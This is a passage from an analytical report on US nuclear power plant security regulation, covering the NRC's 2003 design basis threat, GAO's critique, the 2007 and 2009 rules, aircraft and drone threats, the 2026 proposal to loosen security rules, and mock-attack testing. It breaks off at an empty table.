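The commissioners' decision to remove two weapons is the hardest to explain. The staff had reported that one had turned up in weapons caches in the United States, although nobody had used it in an attack there. The other was readily available and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The decision memorandum gave no reason for leaving them out. One commissioner wrote that they were typical of an enemy of the United States. Another accepted that the threat had grown, but wanted the staff to study whether private guards could reasonably face such weapons. A third wanted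 both weapons in the standard, along with others the staff had not recommended. He told GAO that he backed one of them partly because plants could afford to defend against it.

Commissioners also disagreed about the size of the bomb. One preferred the larger bomb from an earlier draft. He recognised that some sites lacked the space to place barriers far enough out, and suggested exempting those sites and having them prepare for a smaller bomb. His idea is a good answer to part of the industry's case, because a shortage of land at some plants did not by itself justify a smaller bomb for all of them.

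Three commissioners thought the staff's figure for the weight of attackers' equipment needed more study, since heavily loaded attackers move more slowly. They relied on the NRC's long-standing assumption that screening and monitoring make an insider threat less likely. The assumption applied only to plants that repeated background checks periodically, tested workers for drugs and alcohol, gave them psychological evaluations and had a supervisor review them every year.

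Licensees had to submit new security plans within a year and put them into effect by 29 October 2004. The commissioners also promised the industry a period of "regulatory stability" without major new security rules, so it could adjust.

### GAO's criticisms and the NRC's reply

GAO thought the NRC's process was generally logical but made two criticisms. The first was that the threat analysts collected the industry's objections while they were studying the intelligence, and made changes the industry wanted even though the intelligence had not changed. The head of the threat assessment staff denied that industry views alone had driven any change. GAO did not claim to have disproved this, but it found both an opportunity for industry influence and the appearance of it.

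The vehicle bomb is the best evidence for GAO's suspicion. The staff settled on exactly the industry's figure for its size, partly because they considered it impractical to defend against a larger bomb. The commissioners should consider whether a defence is practical, but practicality is not evidence of what terrorists are likely to use. Because the staff had already factored it in, the commissioners no longer had a recommendation based on the threat alone.

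GAO's other criticism was that the commissioners had no criteria for deciding what private guards could reasonably be expected to defend against. GAO did not object to the commissioners making such judgments, but it wanted them to set out which factors counted, whether cost was one of them, and how much weight each carried. It argued that the reasoning behind the standard needed to be especially clear because the public could not see the standard's details.

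Luis Reyes, who managed the agency's staff, sent its reply on 23 February 2006. The NRC (2006) explained that it had deliberately asked for comments while still analysing the threat, because plants needed better security quickly after September 11. It said it had since returned to its usual practice of drafting first and consulting afterwards. It denied that its decisions were arbitrary, and argued that detailed criteria could unduly restrict its judgment and that the commissioners' written votes already explained their reasons.

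The NRC's argument about speed is reasonable for 2003. Its argument about criteria is weaker, because it objected to a rigid formula when GAO had asked for general factors. The written votes did not settle the matter either, since the commissioners gave different reasons for the same result.

GAO later marked both recommendations as implemented. For the first, the NRC decided that a different branch of its security office would initially evaluate industry comments. The threat analysts would not be responsible for collecting comments until they had given senior managers an initial assessment. This is an improvement, although it still lets the analysts deal with industry later.

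GAO was generous about the second recommendation. It cited the 2007 rule, with its new list of threats and its explanation of the 1967 regulation, as evidence that the NRC had developed criteria. But in the notice for that rule, the NRC again refused to adopt detailed criteria, repeating its argument that they would limit its judgment. It named some considerations, such as weapons and tactics that private guards cannot legally use, but never explained how it weighs them, as GAO had asked it to do.

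### The Energy Department's stricter standard

The Department of Energy has a threat standard for sites where attackers might attempt radiological sabotage. The NRC's staff had told the commissioners that the agency was committed to comparable protection for comparable facilities, but GAO found the NRC's April 2003 standard generally less demanding than the department's October 2004 standard.

The two agencies had analysed vehicle bombs and terrorist cells in similar ways. They differed most on weapons and equipment. The department's list included several weapons that the NRC's did not, and adding them to the NRC's standard would have forced power plants to take substantial extra measures. The NRC's staff had considered some of these weapons for the standard but then removed them.

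NRC officials objected to comparisons with the department's nuclear weapons sites, which have an even stricter standard. Their objection was reasonable, since the theft of a weapon could be far worse than sabotage at a power plant and would probably take a more capable force. But it does not explain why the NRC required less than the department did against sabotage, where the harm is of the same kind. The more likely explanation is the one the staff and commissioners gave in 2003, that terrorists rarely used some of the weapons and that private guards could not reasonably be expected to face others. The department was also setting a standard for the government's own sites, while the NRC was imposing costs on companies that could object.

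GAO compared the two agencies' requirements but did not check how well the department's sites had carried out theirs. The gap between the standards therefore doesn't show that those sites were better protected.

### The Energy Policy Act of 2005 and the 2007 rule

The orders of 2003 bound only existing licensees, and the public regulation still contained the old wording. In the *Energy Policy Act of 2005*, Congress told the NRC to revise the standard through a public rulemaking and to consider twelve factors. The main ones were:

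- the events of September 11, 2001
- physical, cyber, biochemical and other terrorist threats
- large numbers of attackers in several coordinated teams
- help from several employees
- suicide attacks
- attacks from the water and the air
- large explosives and modern weapons
- attackers with a sophisticated knowledge of the plant.

The others were long-lasting fires, attacks on shipments of spent fuel, emergency planning, and theft of nuclear material.

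The Act required the NRC to consider these factors but did not require it to include any of them in the standard. In November 2005, the NRC proposed a rule to apply the 2003 orders generally (NRC, 2005), and it received 919 comments. The final rule included some of the factors and left out others. For example, the NRC did not list fires among the attackers' capabilities because it considered them a result of an attack.

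The new wording was broader. The previous sabotage version had described "several persons" with weapons "up to and including" automatic weapons, who might have a four-wheel-drive vehicle and the help of one insider. The NRC dropped the limit to one insider, removed the words "up to", and added boats, boat bombs, attacks by several groups at once, and attackers willing to die. It also added cyber attacks after a commenter pointed out that the rule needed to cover them.

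The revision had little effect on existing licensees. The NRC concluded that they would not have to change their approved security plans, because the orders had already imposed similar requirements and addressed cyber threats. The revision mostly brought the public text into line with what plants were already doing in secret, and it gave the NRC more room to toughen the details later. It also let outsiders question the NRC's assumptions, and the agency's answers are some of the best public evidence of how it thinks.

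Several commenters wanted plants to prepare for at least 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on September 11. The NRC disagreed, and pointed out that one official report had counted four separate hijackings while the FBI had counted a single act by four coordinated teams. Depending on the count, September 11 was either four attacks by about five people each or one attack by 19. The NRC said this was only a small part of its work on the number of attackers. It had also analysed the size of the group in hundreds of terrorist attacks, including a few unusually large ones, and had looked separately at the small number of attacks on protected sites and at terrorist training manuals. The method seems careful, but outsiders can't check whether the result gives enough weight to rare large attacks, which plant operators have most reason to fear.

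Other commenters suspected that the NRC had limited the threat to save companies money. An appeals court had ruled in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what level of protection is adequate, and the NRC denied having done so. It conceded that cost may play a part in the secret documents, where it works out how licensees can meet the standard. The denial is hard to reconcile with the history of the 2003 orders, on which the 2007 rule drew. The staff had asked the industry about costs and passed the answers to the commissioners, who then ordered a study of what it would cost to defend against one of the weapons they had removed from the threat. Cost was clearly part of the discussion, though this does not prove that it decided the outcome.

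### The exclusion of aircraft

Most of the comments on the draft rule were about attacks from the air. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reported that the new rule covered attacks from land, water and the internet, "but not air". Many people found this strange, since an attack with airliners had led to the revision.

The NRC argued that only military weapons, such as anti-aircraft missiles, could actively stop a plane, and that these should be left to the Defense Department. Even if a company had them, it would have very little time to identify a hostile aircraft and get permission to fire, and the wreckage or the missile might hit people nearby. The government had also made hijacking harder through stronger cockpit doors, more air marshals and better passenger screening, which protect every target, not only nuclear plants.

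These are good reasons not to give missiles to a power company, but most of the critics were asking for a physical barrier instead. In July 2004 the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a citizens' group, had petitioned the NRC to make plants build "beamhenges", shields of steel beams and cables set some distance from the important buildings to break up an incoming jet. About 820 of the comments supported this or a similar barrier. With a shield, nobody has to get permission to fire or decide whether a plane is hostile. A company that can build a barrier against trucks might be able to build one against planes too, so the NRC could not dismiss the idea just by citing the limits of private guards.

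The NRC responded that plants did not need the shields. Detailed engineering studies it had commissioned of a limited number of plants found a low likelihood that a large airliner would both damage the reactor core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health. If radioactivity did escape, there would be time to limit the harm through measures on the site. The NRC had been ordering plants to prepare such measures since February 2002, and Holt and Andrews noted that a broader security rule of March 2009 also required procedures for specific aircraft threats.

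Whether the NRC was right depends mainly on those studies. If an airliner is unlikely to cause a release, a steel shield at every plant would be an expensive way to reduce a small risk. But the studies covered only some plants, and the NRC was still planning more studies when it issued the rule. The critics had shown that a shield was conceivable, and the NRC's notice contains no estimate of what one would cost or how well it would work.

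Some commenters responded that if private guards could not deal with an air attack, the government should take over security at the plants. The NRC replied that it had no authority to do so, and repeated its view from 1976 that federal guards would confuse the chain of command. Federal guards would not have solved the problem in any case, since guards on the ground cannot stop an airliner. The critics needed a commitment from the military or the aviation authorities to protect the plants, but the NRC could offer only coordination, such as an exercise it held in March 2006 with the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. Opponents challenged the 2007 rule in a federal appeals court, which upheld it in 2009.

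### Drones

In 2007 the NRC was thinking mainly of airliners. Small drones are harder to classify, because they are aircraft that an attacker can carry to the site in a bag. On two consecutive nights in late September 2019, guards at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona reported several drones flying over the site. The authorities never publicly identified who flew them.

Around the same time, the NRC decided not to require licensees to defend against drones. It had concluded that the drones then on sale would not let attackers cause radiological sabotage or steal nuclear material. It also reasoned that aerial photographs would help attackers little, because the threat standard already assumes they know the plant well.

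This is plausible for a hobby drone on its own, which could not carry enough explosive to break open a reactor's containment building. It is less convincing for drones that support a ground assault. Attackers who already know where the pumps are could still use drones to watch the guards move in real time, and even a small explosive could kill a guard in an exposed position. The flights over Palo Verde showed that unknown people could fly drones over a major nuclear plant on two consecutive nights, though not that anyone planned such an attack.

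More evidence has come from Ukraine, where both sides have used cheap drones to find and kill soldiers since 2022. This evidence fits awkwardly into the NRC's screening process, because the staff give less weight to weapons from war zones and more to equipment that is easy to buy, and drones are both. Ease of purchase seems more important here, since a buyer in the United States can get a capable drone without smuggling anything or attracting much attention.

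The public standard had not changed by 16 July 2026. The Code of Federal Regulations still listed land and water vehicles and a cyber attack, but not aircraft or drones. The NRC may have added drones to the secret documents without outsiders knowing. The public text arguably allows this, because it covers hand-carried equipment, which could include a small drone.

The limits on what guards may shoot at are a weak reason for leaving drones out of the standard. Federal law treats drones as aircraft, and private guards have generally had no authority to shoot them down or jam them, so requiring plants to prepare for drones would raise a version of the NRC's old argument about aircraft. But a plant can put a roof or a net over a guard post without anyone's permission, and this costs far less than a steel shield against an airliner.

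## From the emergency orders of 2002 and 2003 to today's plant security rules

The NRC issued the April 2003 design basis threat in one of several orders it used to rebuild plant security after September 11, 2001. On the day of the attacks, the agency advised power plants to go to their highest level of security, and it sent further advisories over the following months. Licensees generally followed them, but the advisories were not legally binding, and the binding regulations had been written for a less capable enemy.

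The NRC began issuing orders in February 2002. Holt and Andrews give the dates of the orders, and GAO gives the deadline for plants to carry out their new security plans.

| Date | Step | Content |
|---|---|---|
| From 11 September 2001 | Advisories | Plants should go to their highest security level and stay alert |
| 25 February 2002 | Order on interim measures | More guards, patrols and barriers, vehicle checks farther from the plant, and preparations for large fires and explosions |
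| 7 January 2003 | Order on access | Stricter conditions for entering a plant |
| 29 April 2003 | Three orders | The new threat standard, minimum training and qualifications for guards, and limits on guards' working hours |
| 29 April 2004 | Deadline | Licensees submit new security plans |
| 29 October 2004 | Deadline | Licensees have the new plans in force |

The NRC can make an order effective immediately if it finds that public safety or security requires doing so. The licensee may ask for a hearing but usually has to comply in the meantime. Before requiring changes at existing plants, the NRC normally has to show that the benefit is substantial and justifies the expense. That test does not apply to measures the NRC considers necessary for adequate protection, and the agency put the post-2001 orders in this category.

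The first order came five and a half months after the attacks. The NRC did not propose a general rule on most of the same subjects until October 2006, and it published the final text in March 2009. Even under the orders, plants had until October 2004, more than three years after the attacks, to be ready for the new threat standard. They had to hire and train guards and build barriers, and a faster legal process could not shorten that work much.

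The public had no chance to comment before the orders took effect, and the NRC kept most of the details secret. The industry got to comment on the most important order, because the NRC had asked licensees and their trade body what a tougher threat standard would cost. Some secrecy was unavoidable, but the agency probably heard much more from the companies that would have to pay than from the people who lived near their plants.

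The orders also did not cover future licensees, so the NRC would have had to impose the newer requirements separately on anyone planning a reactor in 2005. Issuing orders first and a rule later was a sensible response to a sudden threat, but it would have been better if the rule had taken less than seven years.

### What the plants built

GAO's auditors visited four sites, one in each of the NRC's regions, to see what the orders had changed. All four had added cameras and random patrols in the outer, owner-controlled area, where there was little for a saboteur to attack but guards could spot him early. They had put up fences and blocked entrances to slow attackers down. They had also built bullet-resistant posts with gun ports, raised the minimum number of guards on duty, and given guards more training.

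The sites used these measures in different ways. Two relied mainly on stopping attackers outside the buildings that held vital equipment. One of them, which had a lot of open land, installed a second intrusion alarm system far from the reactor, though the NRC did not require it. The other two also placed guards inside, and one of these concentrated on "choke points" that attackers would have to pass. Its managers did this because guards in outdoor posts on one side of the site might have received higher doses of radiation.

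The larger vehicle bomb in the new threat standard led to the most visible construction. Plants built a second ring of barriers outside the one they already had around the reactor. Most used rows of steel-reinforced concrete blocks, and one used boulders weighing up to 7 tons. Guards searched vehicles at the outer ring while colleagues watched from armoured posts, then searched them again at the inner ring. Two plants kept their gates closed and required two guards in separate places to act together to open one. The other two generally left their gates open, and a single guard could close them.

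The order on working hours limited guards to 72 hours in any seven days. Most of the guards GAO interviewed said they were not generally tired on the job and that their training was adequate or had improved.

GAO was impressed by the effort but did not test whether the defences worked, and it warned against generalising from four sites. Its security experts noticed that in one armoured post, curtains that kept out the sun also blocked the guard's view, and video equipment stood in front of several gun ports. GAO also read 18 reports of routine security inspections by the NRC. In 12 of them, the inspectors had found something that needed correction, such as a failing alarm system or missing parts of the training.

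The industry said it spent over $1.2 billion on security improvements between the attacks and early 2006, or about $18 million a site, but costs varied greatly. One licensee told GAO that it had spent another $37 million in six months after a poor performance in a mock attack. It raised guard posts that had stood at ground level, demolished buildings that could have hidden attackers, and put more guards near the vital equipment. The plant already had concrete blocks, cameras and armoured posts before the exercise, so it might have passed a checklist inspection.

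Orders about training and hours could not guarantee that guards would pay attention. In 2007 a local television station broadcast recordings of inattentive guards at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, and the NRC confirmed that several had been inattentive on several occasions. The plant's owner, Exelon, ended its contracts with the security company Wackenhut. Holt and Andrews report that the NRC found the plant's security had not been significantly degraded, and in December it required every plant to describe in writing how its managers prevented such lapses. Congressman John Dingell accused the agency of failing to act on credible allegations and refusing to protect the whistleblower. The staff had warned in 1976 that keeping guards alert through long quiet periods was an unsolved problem, and it was still unsolved in 2007.

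### Fires, explosions and aircraft

The order of February 2002 also required plants to prepare in case guards and barriers failed. Each plant had to be able to cool the reactor core and the spent fuel and preserve the containment building even after losing a large part of the site to fire or explosion, whatever the cause. For example, the crew might bring in a portable pump with its own engine, or open a valve by hand after the control room had lost power.

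Spent fuel was a particular concern because it sits in pools outside the containment building. If attackers drained a pool, the metal tubes around the fuel could overheat and catch fire. The National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2005 that a successful attack on a pool would be difficult but possible, and that such a fire could release large amounts of radioactive material. It recommended placing the hottest fuel among cooler fuel and installing water sprays. Congress then gave the NRC $21 million to study the pools site by site.

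The advantage of these measures over the threat standard is that nobody has to guess how many attackers will come or what they will carry. A portable pump works equally well after an airliner crash, a truck bomb or an ordinary accident. But people must reach it and connect it, which they may not be able to do while attackers are still shooting. The NRC made the requirement permanent in its 2009 security rule. In 2019 it moved the requirement into a wider regulation on extreme events, written after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, when a tsunami cut off cooling to several Japanese reactors.

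The NRC went further for new reactors. In October 2007 it proposed that designers take into account the impact of a large commercial aircraft, and it issued the final rule in 2009. Designers must analyse such a crash and include practical features so that, with little help from the operators, the core stays cooled or the containment stays intact, and the spent fuel stays cooled or its pool remains undamaged. Westinghouse had already asked the NRC in May 2007 to approve a design change that would line both sides of the AP1000 reactor's concrete containment with steel plates.

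The rule did not require the owners of operating reactors to do the same, although an old plant is no harder to hit than a new one. Thicker walls cost far less to add during design than after construction, and the NRC thought that its engineering studies and the measures for large fires justified exempting existing plants from the requirement.

The aircraft rule later became part of the deregulation that followed Executive Order 14300. In December 2025 the NRC asked for comments by 2 January 2026 on a "sunset rule", which would set expiry dates for regulations. *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports advanced reactors, records that the NRC completed the sunset rule on 8 January but withdrew part of it. It lists the aircraft impact assessment separately, with a proposal dated 3 December 2025 and a further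 step on 8 April 2026. The NRC therefore seems to have withdrawn the aircraft provision in January and returned to it in April. The timeline gives no outcome, so it is unclear whether designers of new reactors must still make the assessment.

### The 2009 security rule

The NRC published its general rule on power-plant security on 27 March 2009. It brought most of the post-2001 requirements into the public regulations and added some new ones. It set a firm minimum of ten armed responders, whereas the old regulation had required "nominally" ten and allowed the NRC to accept as few as five. It also made plants review their security programmes every 24 months, and check that security changes did not harm safety and that safety changes did not harm security. A new locked gate, for instance, might stop an intruder but also delay an operator who has to reach a valve.

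The most novel part was 10 CFR 73.54, on cybersecurity. A plant must protect the computers and networks that serve safety, security or emergency preparedness against cyber attacks up to the level of the threat standard. It identifies which digital systems need protection, applies a set of controls to them, and maintains the programme under a plan the NRC has approved. The regulation states the required result, and the details are in guidance. Plants can follow a guide written by the NRC or one from the industry's trade body.

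The NRC (2026) reports that all operating plants have carried out their cybersecurity plans. It also reports that no licensee has ever notified it under the separate regulation that covers certain cyber incidents, because licensees used its ordinary safety and security reports instead. This is somewhat reassuring, but a lack of notifications is weak evidence about attacks that nobody noticed.

Cybersecurity also makes it harder to divide responsibility between companies and the state. The NRC describes the threat standard as focused on attackers who do not work for a government, but many of the most capable hackers work for one. A power company clearly should not have to fight off a foreign army. Excusing it from defending its computers against a foreign intelligence service is harder to justify, because the company owns the computers, chooses the software and is the only one in a position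 to disconnect them.

### The proposal of June 2026

On 23 June 2026 the NRC proposed to loosen much of the 2009 rule. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) called the 253-page proposal an "omnibus" because it also covers drug testing, spent fuel storage and security clearances. The White House office that reviews regulations had the draft from 18 May until about 11 June, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). The public had until 27 July to comment.

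In general, the NRC argues that a regulation should state the result and let the plant decide how to achieve it. For instance, the current rule requires a certain level of lighting because guards once had to spot intruders by eye. Modern sensors can detect a person in the dark, so the NRC would require detection and drop the lighting requirement. It would treat searches, barriers and parts of guard training in much the same way, and would make drills less frequent. The old methods would mostly remain in guidance, as suggestions.

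This argument works well for lamps but less well where the result is hard to measure. An inspector can count ten guards, but whether seven could defeat a determined attack is a matter of judgment, and the plant's owner saves money if the answer is yes.

#### "High" and "reasonable" assurance

The security regulations require "high assurance" that a plant can protect itself, whereas the safety regulations require "reasonable assurance". The NRC proposed using "reasonable assurance" in both, relying on a decision of 5 October 2016 about options for the mock-attack programme. In that decision, the commissioners found that the two phrases were functionally equivalent and that nobody should apply the security rules with a "zero risk" mentality.

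If the phrases have meant the same thing since 2016, changing the word should alter little in practice. The commissioners also made a fair point about zero risk, since no guard force can guarantee that it will defeat every attack. But an ordinary reader would think that "high" is a stricter standard than "reasonable", and the NRC declared the two equivalent in an internal decision on inspections, without inviting public comment. The change would make it harder for a later commission or a court to restore the stricter meaning. It would also remove a useful reminder that attackers, unlike earthquakes, look for the weakest point.

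#### A radiation limit in place of core damage

At present a plant must be able to prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of the spent fuel. Under the proposal it would have to prevent a release of radioactive material that would expose people to more than certain doses. For most plants the reference dose is 25 rem, five times what a radiation worker may normally receive in a year. The NRC applies it to a person at the edge of the plant's exclusion area for any two hours after the release begins, and to a person at the outer edge of the surrounding low-population zone for the entire time the cloud takes to pass.

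The NRC wants a test that suits every kind of reactor, because some new designs have no conventional core and "core damage" may not mean much for them. The agency expects existing plants to meet the new test by continuing to prevent core damage.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC's security rules, thinks the new test is far too weak. In the group's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Edwin Lyman, its director of nuclear power safety, argued that the test would make it acceptable for terrorists to cause a worse disaster than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

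Lyman is right about the numbers. At Three Mile Island much of the core melted but the containment held, and the NRC estimated that nobody off the site could have received more than 0.1 rem. An attack could cause a release many times larger and still leave the dose below 25 rem. Designers use the 25 rem figure to compare safety features, and the regulation from which the NRC took it warns that it is not meant as an acceptable emergency dose for the public.

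The present test, which requires guards to prevent core damage, also leaves a margin for error, because the containment may still hold the radioactive material in if the guards fail. A plant allowed to count on the containment from the start has less protection left when something goes wrong, and attackers with explosives may damage the containment as well.

The NRC seems unsure how much the change would achieve. It asked the public how the new test would affect existing plants. It also asked whether the test would help future plants, since another regulation, 10 CFR 73.100, already offers new reactors a flexible goal, and the proposal would let more applicants use it. If new designs can use 73.100, it is hard to see why the NRC needs to rewrite the goal for existing plants.

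#### Plants without an achievable target

The dose test matters most when combined with a new idea, the "achievable target set". A target set is the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would let attackers cause radiological sabotage. If either of two pumps can cool a reactor, for example, attackers have to wreck both, so the pair is a target set.

The NRC would call a target set achievable if it meets three conditions. The attackers in the threat standard must be able to destroy or disable it. Its loss must lead irreversibly to a release above the dose limit. And the plant must be unable to recover after the attackers have been stopped and before the release exceeds that limit. If the crew could connect a third pump in time, the pair would no longer qualify.

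Owners who choose this approach would have to analyse their own site, and the result would decide how much security they need:

- If no achievable target set exists even when nobody does anything to help, the plant is exempt from the rest of the main physical security regulation. It must still follow other rules, including those on cybersecurity and drug testing, and a lighter version of the rules on screening staff.
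- If none exists only because of active measures, such as alarms, armed guards or a crew with a portable pump, the plant must have security plans but can limit them to making sure that those measures work.
- If an achievable target set does exist, the full regulation applies.

An exemption may be reasonable for a small reactor that cools itself and holds little fuel, because there is no reason to pay guards to prevent a release that attackers cannot cause. The exemption also rewards designers for solving security problems early, and the NRC would require them to consider safety and security together. The NRC observed that designers of the existing plants had not considered security at first, which is partly why those plants need so many guards.

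The proposal's weakness is how much it would depend on the threat standard. A mistake in the standard may now leave a plant with too few guards or badly placed ones, but under the proposal it could leave a plant with no armed guards. If the secret details omit a weapon that attackers have, such as an armed drone, an analysis could wrongly find that no target is achievable. The company producing the analysis would save a great deal of money from that finding, so the NRC would need engineers and threat analysts who could challenge the analysis, at a time when the agency is losing experienced staff.

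In 2002 the NRC ordered plants to have pumps and procedures for fires and explosions as a last resort in case security failed. But a plant could now cite such equipment as a reason to need less security.

#### Guards and police

The NRC would abolish the minimum of ten armed responders and let each licensee work out its own number. This may change little for large plants. GAO found in 2006 that sites typically had more responders than the NRC required, and three of the four it visited had more guards on duty than the minimum. The fixed number probably matters more to small reactors, whose owners could not easily pay for ten guards around the clock.

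Under the proposal, existing and future plants could also rely partly or wholly on the police or another outside armed force. A licensee would need the NRC's approval before relying wholly on outside forces, but the proposal does not set this condition for partial reliance.

Lyman objected that local police have other duties, may arrive late, and lack the training and resources to fight modern terrorists. In 1976 the NRC's own staff had similar doubts about relying on the police. Lyman's group said that owners could "fire" their guards, but left out that they would need the NRC's approval. That approval is a safeguard only if the NRC sometimes refuses it. The NRC would have to see evidence that a particular police force could arrive, armed and in sufficient numbers, before attackers reached their target. This might be easy to show for a reactor that takes days to overheat, but it would probably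 be very hard for a conventional plant.

#### Checks on insiders

The proposal would relax some of the checks meant to keep dangerous people out of plants. Owners would no longer have to repeat credit checks on people who already have access. Supervisors who see an employee often enough to judge his behaviour could skip the annual review, and most employees would face fewer random drug tests. Owners could also delay full screening at a new reactor until they load the fuel, whereas they now have to start before the fuel arrives.

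Each change is defensible by itself. The NRC argued that criminal records and day-to-day observation reveal more than a second credit check, and it would reward owners who join an FBI service that reports new arrests continuously. That service may well be better than a check every few years. But when the commissioners decided in 2003 how much violence to expect from an insider, they assumed that plants tested workers for drugs and had a supervisor review each worker every year. The NRC does not reconsider that judgment in its notice, even though it loosens those checks.

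#### Savings and oversight

The NRC estimated that the whole proposal would save $561 million over 30 years, discounting future savings at 7 percent a year, or $1.01 billion at 3 percent. Almost all the savings would go to the industry, and less than $7 million to the agency.

This comes to between $45 million and $52 million a year. The country has a little over 50 operating plant sites, so the average is about $1 million a site. If a guard costs $100,000 a year, that would pay for about ten guards. The average site had 75 in the industry's 2008 count. Lyman claims that the rule's clear purpose is to let owners slash their spending on security. The estimate supports his claim that spending would fall, but it is too small to suggest that the NRC expects most plants to dismiss their guards. If many owners used the new options, both the savings and the loss of protection would presumably be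 larger.

An existing plant that meets the current main security regulation would also meet the new version, so its owner could choose which of the looser provisions to adopt. But the NRC acknowledged that a separate change could force some plants to alter their security if they keep less than Category I amounts of special nuclear material outside the protected area. The NRC would examine a new plant's security plan before approving it. If an existing plant changed its programme to fit the new criteria, the agency would generally rely on inspectors to verify the result. This makes inspections more important, but Camacho reported that the NRC has been considering fewer of them.

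The NRC also asked whether relaxations it had justified by the good record of old reactors should apply to new ones. They probably should not, at least at first, because a company with its first reactor lacks the kind of record, such as twenty years of drills, that gives inspectors some reason to trust an operator.

The Union of Concerned Scientists welcomed one part of the proposal, which would tighten protection against the theft of certain fuels. These include high-assay low-enriched uranium, which many small reactor designs need and which the group thinks could be used in a bomb. For power plants, however, almost all of the proposed changes would loosen the rules.

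### Spent fuel and the timetable

The NRC would also relax security at some stores of spent fuel. Once fuel has cooled for some years, owners can move it from pools into heavy casks. The proposal would let owners switch to lighter requirements for casks that stand apart from an operating reactor, and stop defending them against the threat standard. The NRC reasoned that there is no reactor to attack and that the casks are robust.

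In February 2026 the NRC had already dropped three other rulemakings on spent fuel and nuclear waste, as reported in Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026). The oldest, proposed in December 2007 in response to the September 11 attacks, would have strengthened security and material accounting at the planned Yucca Mountain repository in Nevada. Another would have set drug, alcohol and fatigue rules for staff at a repository. The third would have allowed heavier weapons at more spent fuel sites and for more shipments. The NRC cited its new priorities under Executive Order 14300, the time that had passed, and, for the weapons rule, licensees' lack of interest.

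Dropping them probably does little harm for now, since the country has no working repository and the NRC can still grant the weapons authority by order or through a licence. But a response to September 11 had gone unfinished for more than 18 years, which shows how easily a rule can stall once the NRC no longer sees an emergency.

The 2026 proposal has moved much faster. The NRC began work on it in August 2025, and its *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) gave a target of 23 November 2026 for publishing the final rule, the deadline in the executive order. By 1 September the NRC had moved the target to 12 January 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance. The rule appears to have still been pending in October, when FedScoop reported that the NRC had called a different regulation its first major change to the reactor rules under the order. Plants would have to comply 180 days after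 publication. Until the rule is finished, the NRC is giving lower priority to orders and other actions that might affect the rule's timetable.

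## Testing plant security with mock attacks

The NRC uses force-on-force exercises to test whether a plant's guards, barriers and alarms work together. In these exercises, mock attackers no stronger than the design basis threat try to reach a complete target set of vital equipment. The exercises are the closest the NRC comes to direct evidence that a plant could survive an attack. In April 2026, the commissioners decided to stop running them.

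### How an exercise works

In a background paper for the commissioners, the NRC described how its staff have organised the exercises. Inspectors spend two separate weeks at the plant. In the first week they tour the site, study its written defence strategy and talk through possible attacks. They then write the scenarios and pass them to the mock attackers, who plan the attacks in detail.

Once the inspectors approve the mission plan, the licensee receives it too, because some of its staff have to prepare the simulations and instruct the "controllers", who accompany the participants and act as referees. Both sides then have two weeks before the exercise, or three weeks starting in 2027. The attackers use this time to rehearse, and the licensee can object that a scenario is unrealistic or goes beyond the threat standard.

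The mock attacks take place in the second week at the plant. Both sides carry weapons that fire blanks and laser bursts, and wear sensors that register hits. They simulate explosives and may simulate breaking through barriers. Meanwhile, a separate squad of guards protects the plant. According to Holt and Andrews, the defenders know an attack will come within a period of several hours, but not what form it will take.

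The NRC has called an exercise "effective" if the guards protected the target set, and "ineffective" if the attackers destroyed or disabled all of it in simulation. It has called the result "indeterminate" if an anomaly, such as a serious mistake by the controllers, badly distorted the exercise.

An ineffective exercise led to a formal finding against the licensee, but only a "green" one, the lowest of four grades. This seems lenient for a plant whose guards have just failed to protect the reactor in a test, but the NRC did not rely on the grade to get the problem fixed. Its officials told GAO that inspectors stay at a site until the licensee has corrected the weakness or put adequate temporary measures in place.

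The process takes a lot of work. GAO reported in 2006 that an inspection took about 350 hours on site and typically included three mock attacks over three days.

### The exercises of the 1990s

The NRC has run mock attacks to test plant security since 1991, and until 2001 it visited each site only about once every eight years, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

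By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and at 27 of them (47 percent) the guards could not stop the mock attackers from causing a simulated meltdown (Lyman, 2026, *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*). Lyman adds that the owners had strengthened their security before the tests, so the plants may have been weaker on an ordinary day.

The industry disputed whether such results should count as failures, and it had a point. Attackers who reach the right equipment in an exercise have not proved that the core would melt, because operators might still find another way to cool it. An exercise is also meant to uncover weaknesses so that the plant can fix them. But if attackers reach a whole target set, the guards have failed at their main task, whatever the operators might do afterwards.

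The NRC cancelled the programme in the summer of 1998. Lyman blames pressure from an industry embarrassed by the results. David Orrik, a former Navy SEAL who led the tests, filed a formal internal dissent that August, and several colleagues endorsed it. Senior managers refused to change their minds, so the dissenters went to the press, and the NRC reinstated the programme while it reviewed how to run it.

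The industry then proposed that plants conduct their own exercises while the NRC watched. Orrik dissented again, calling the idea "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". Lyman believes the NRC was about to accept the proposal when the attacks of September 11, 2001 made that politically impossible. Lyman is a committed critic who knew and admired Orrik, so his account of people's motives calls for some caution. But the proposal he describes closely resembles what the commissioners approved in 2026.

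### The redesign after 2001

The NRC suspended the exercises after September 11 while it reviewed its security programme, and relaunched them in November 2004, just after the new threat standard took effect. It now aimed to visit each site every three years. In 2003, GAO had recommended more frequent exercises, laser equipment, and mock attackers who were trained in terrorist tactics and used the full capabilities in the threat standard.

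Before the mock attacks used laser equipment, participants had to judge whether a shot had hit. At one exercise, the lasers revealed that several guards were firing at attackers who were too far away, which the guards might never have learned if people were still judging the hits. The NRC told the plant to cover this in training.

Congress made the exercises mandatory in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The law requires the NRC to conduct security evaluations, including force-on-force exercises, at least once every three years. The exercises must simulate the threat standard as closely as practicable. The NRC must also reduce any conflict of interest that could influence the result, although the law lets the agency decide what is necessary.

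The law does not specify how many mock attacks each evaluation must include, and the number has fallen over time. The NRC gives the following sequence, with the three-year interval unchanged throughout.

| Start | Mock attacks the NRC runs | Licensee-run exercises the NRC observes |
|---|---|---|
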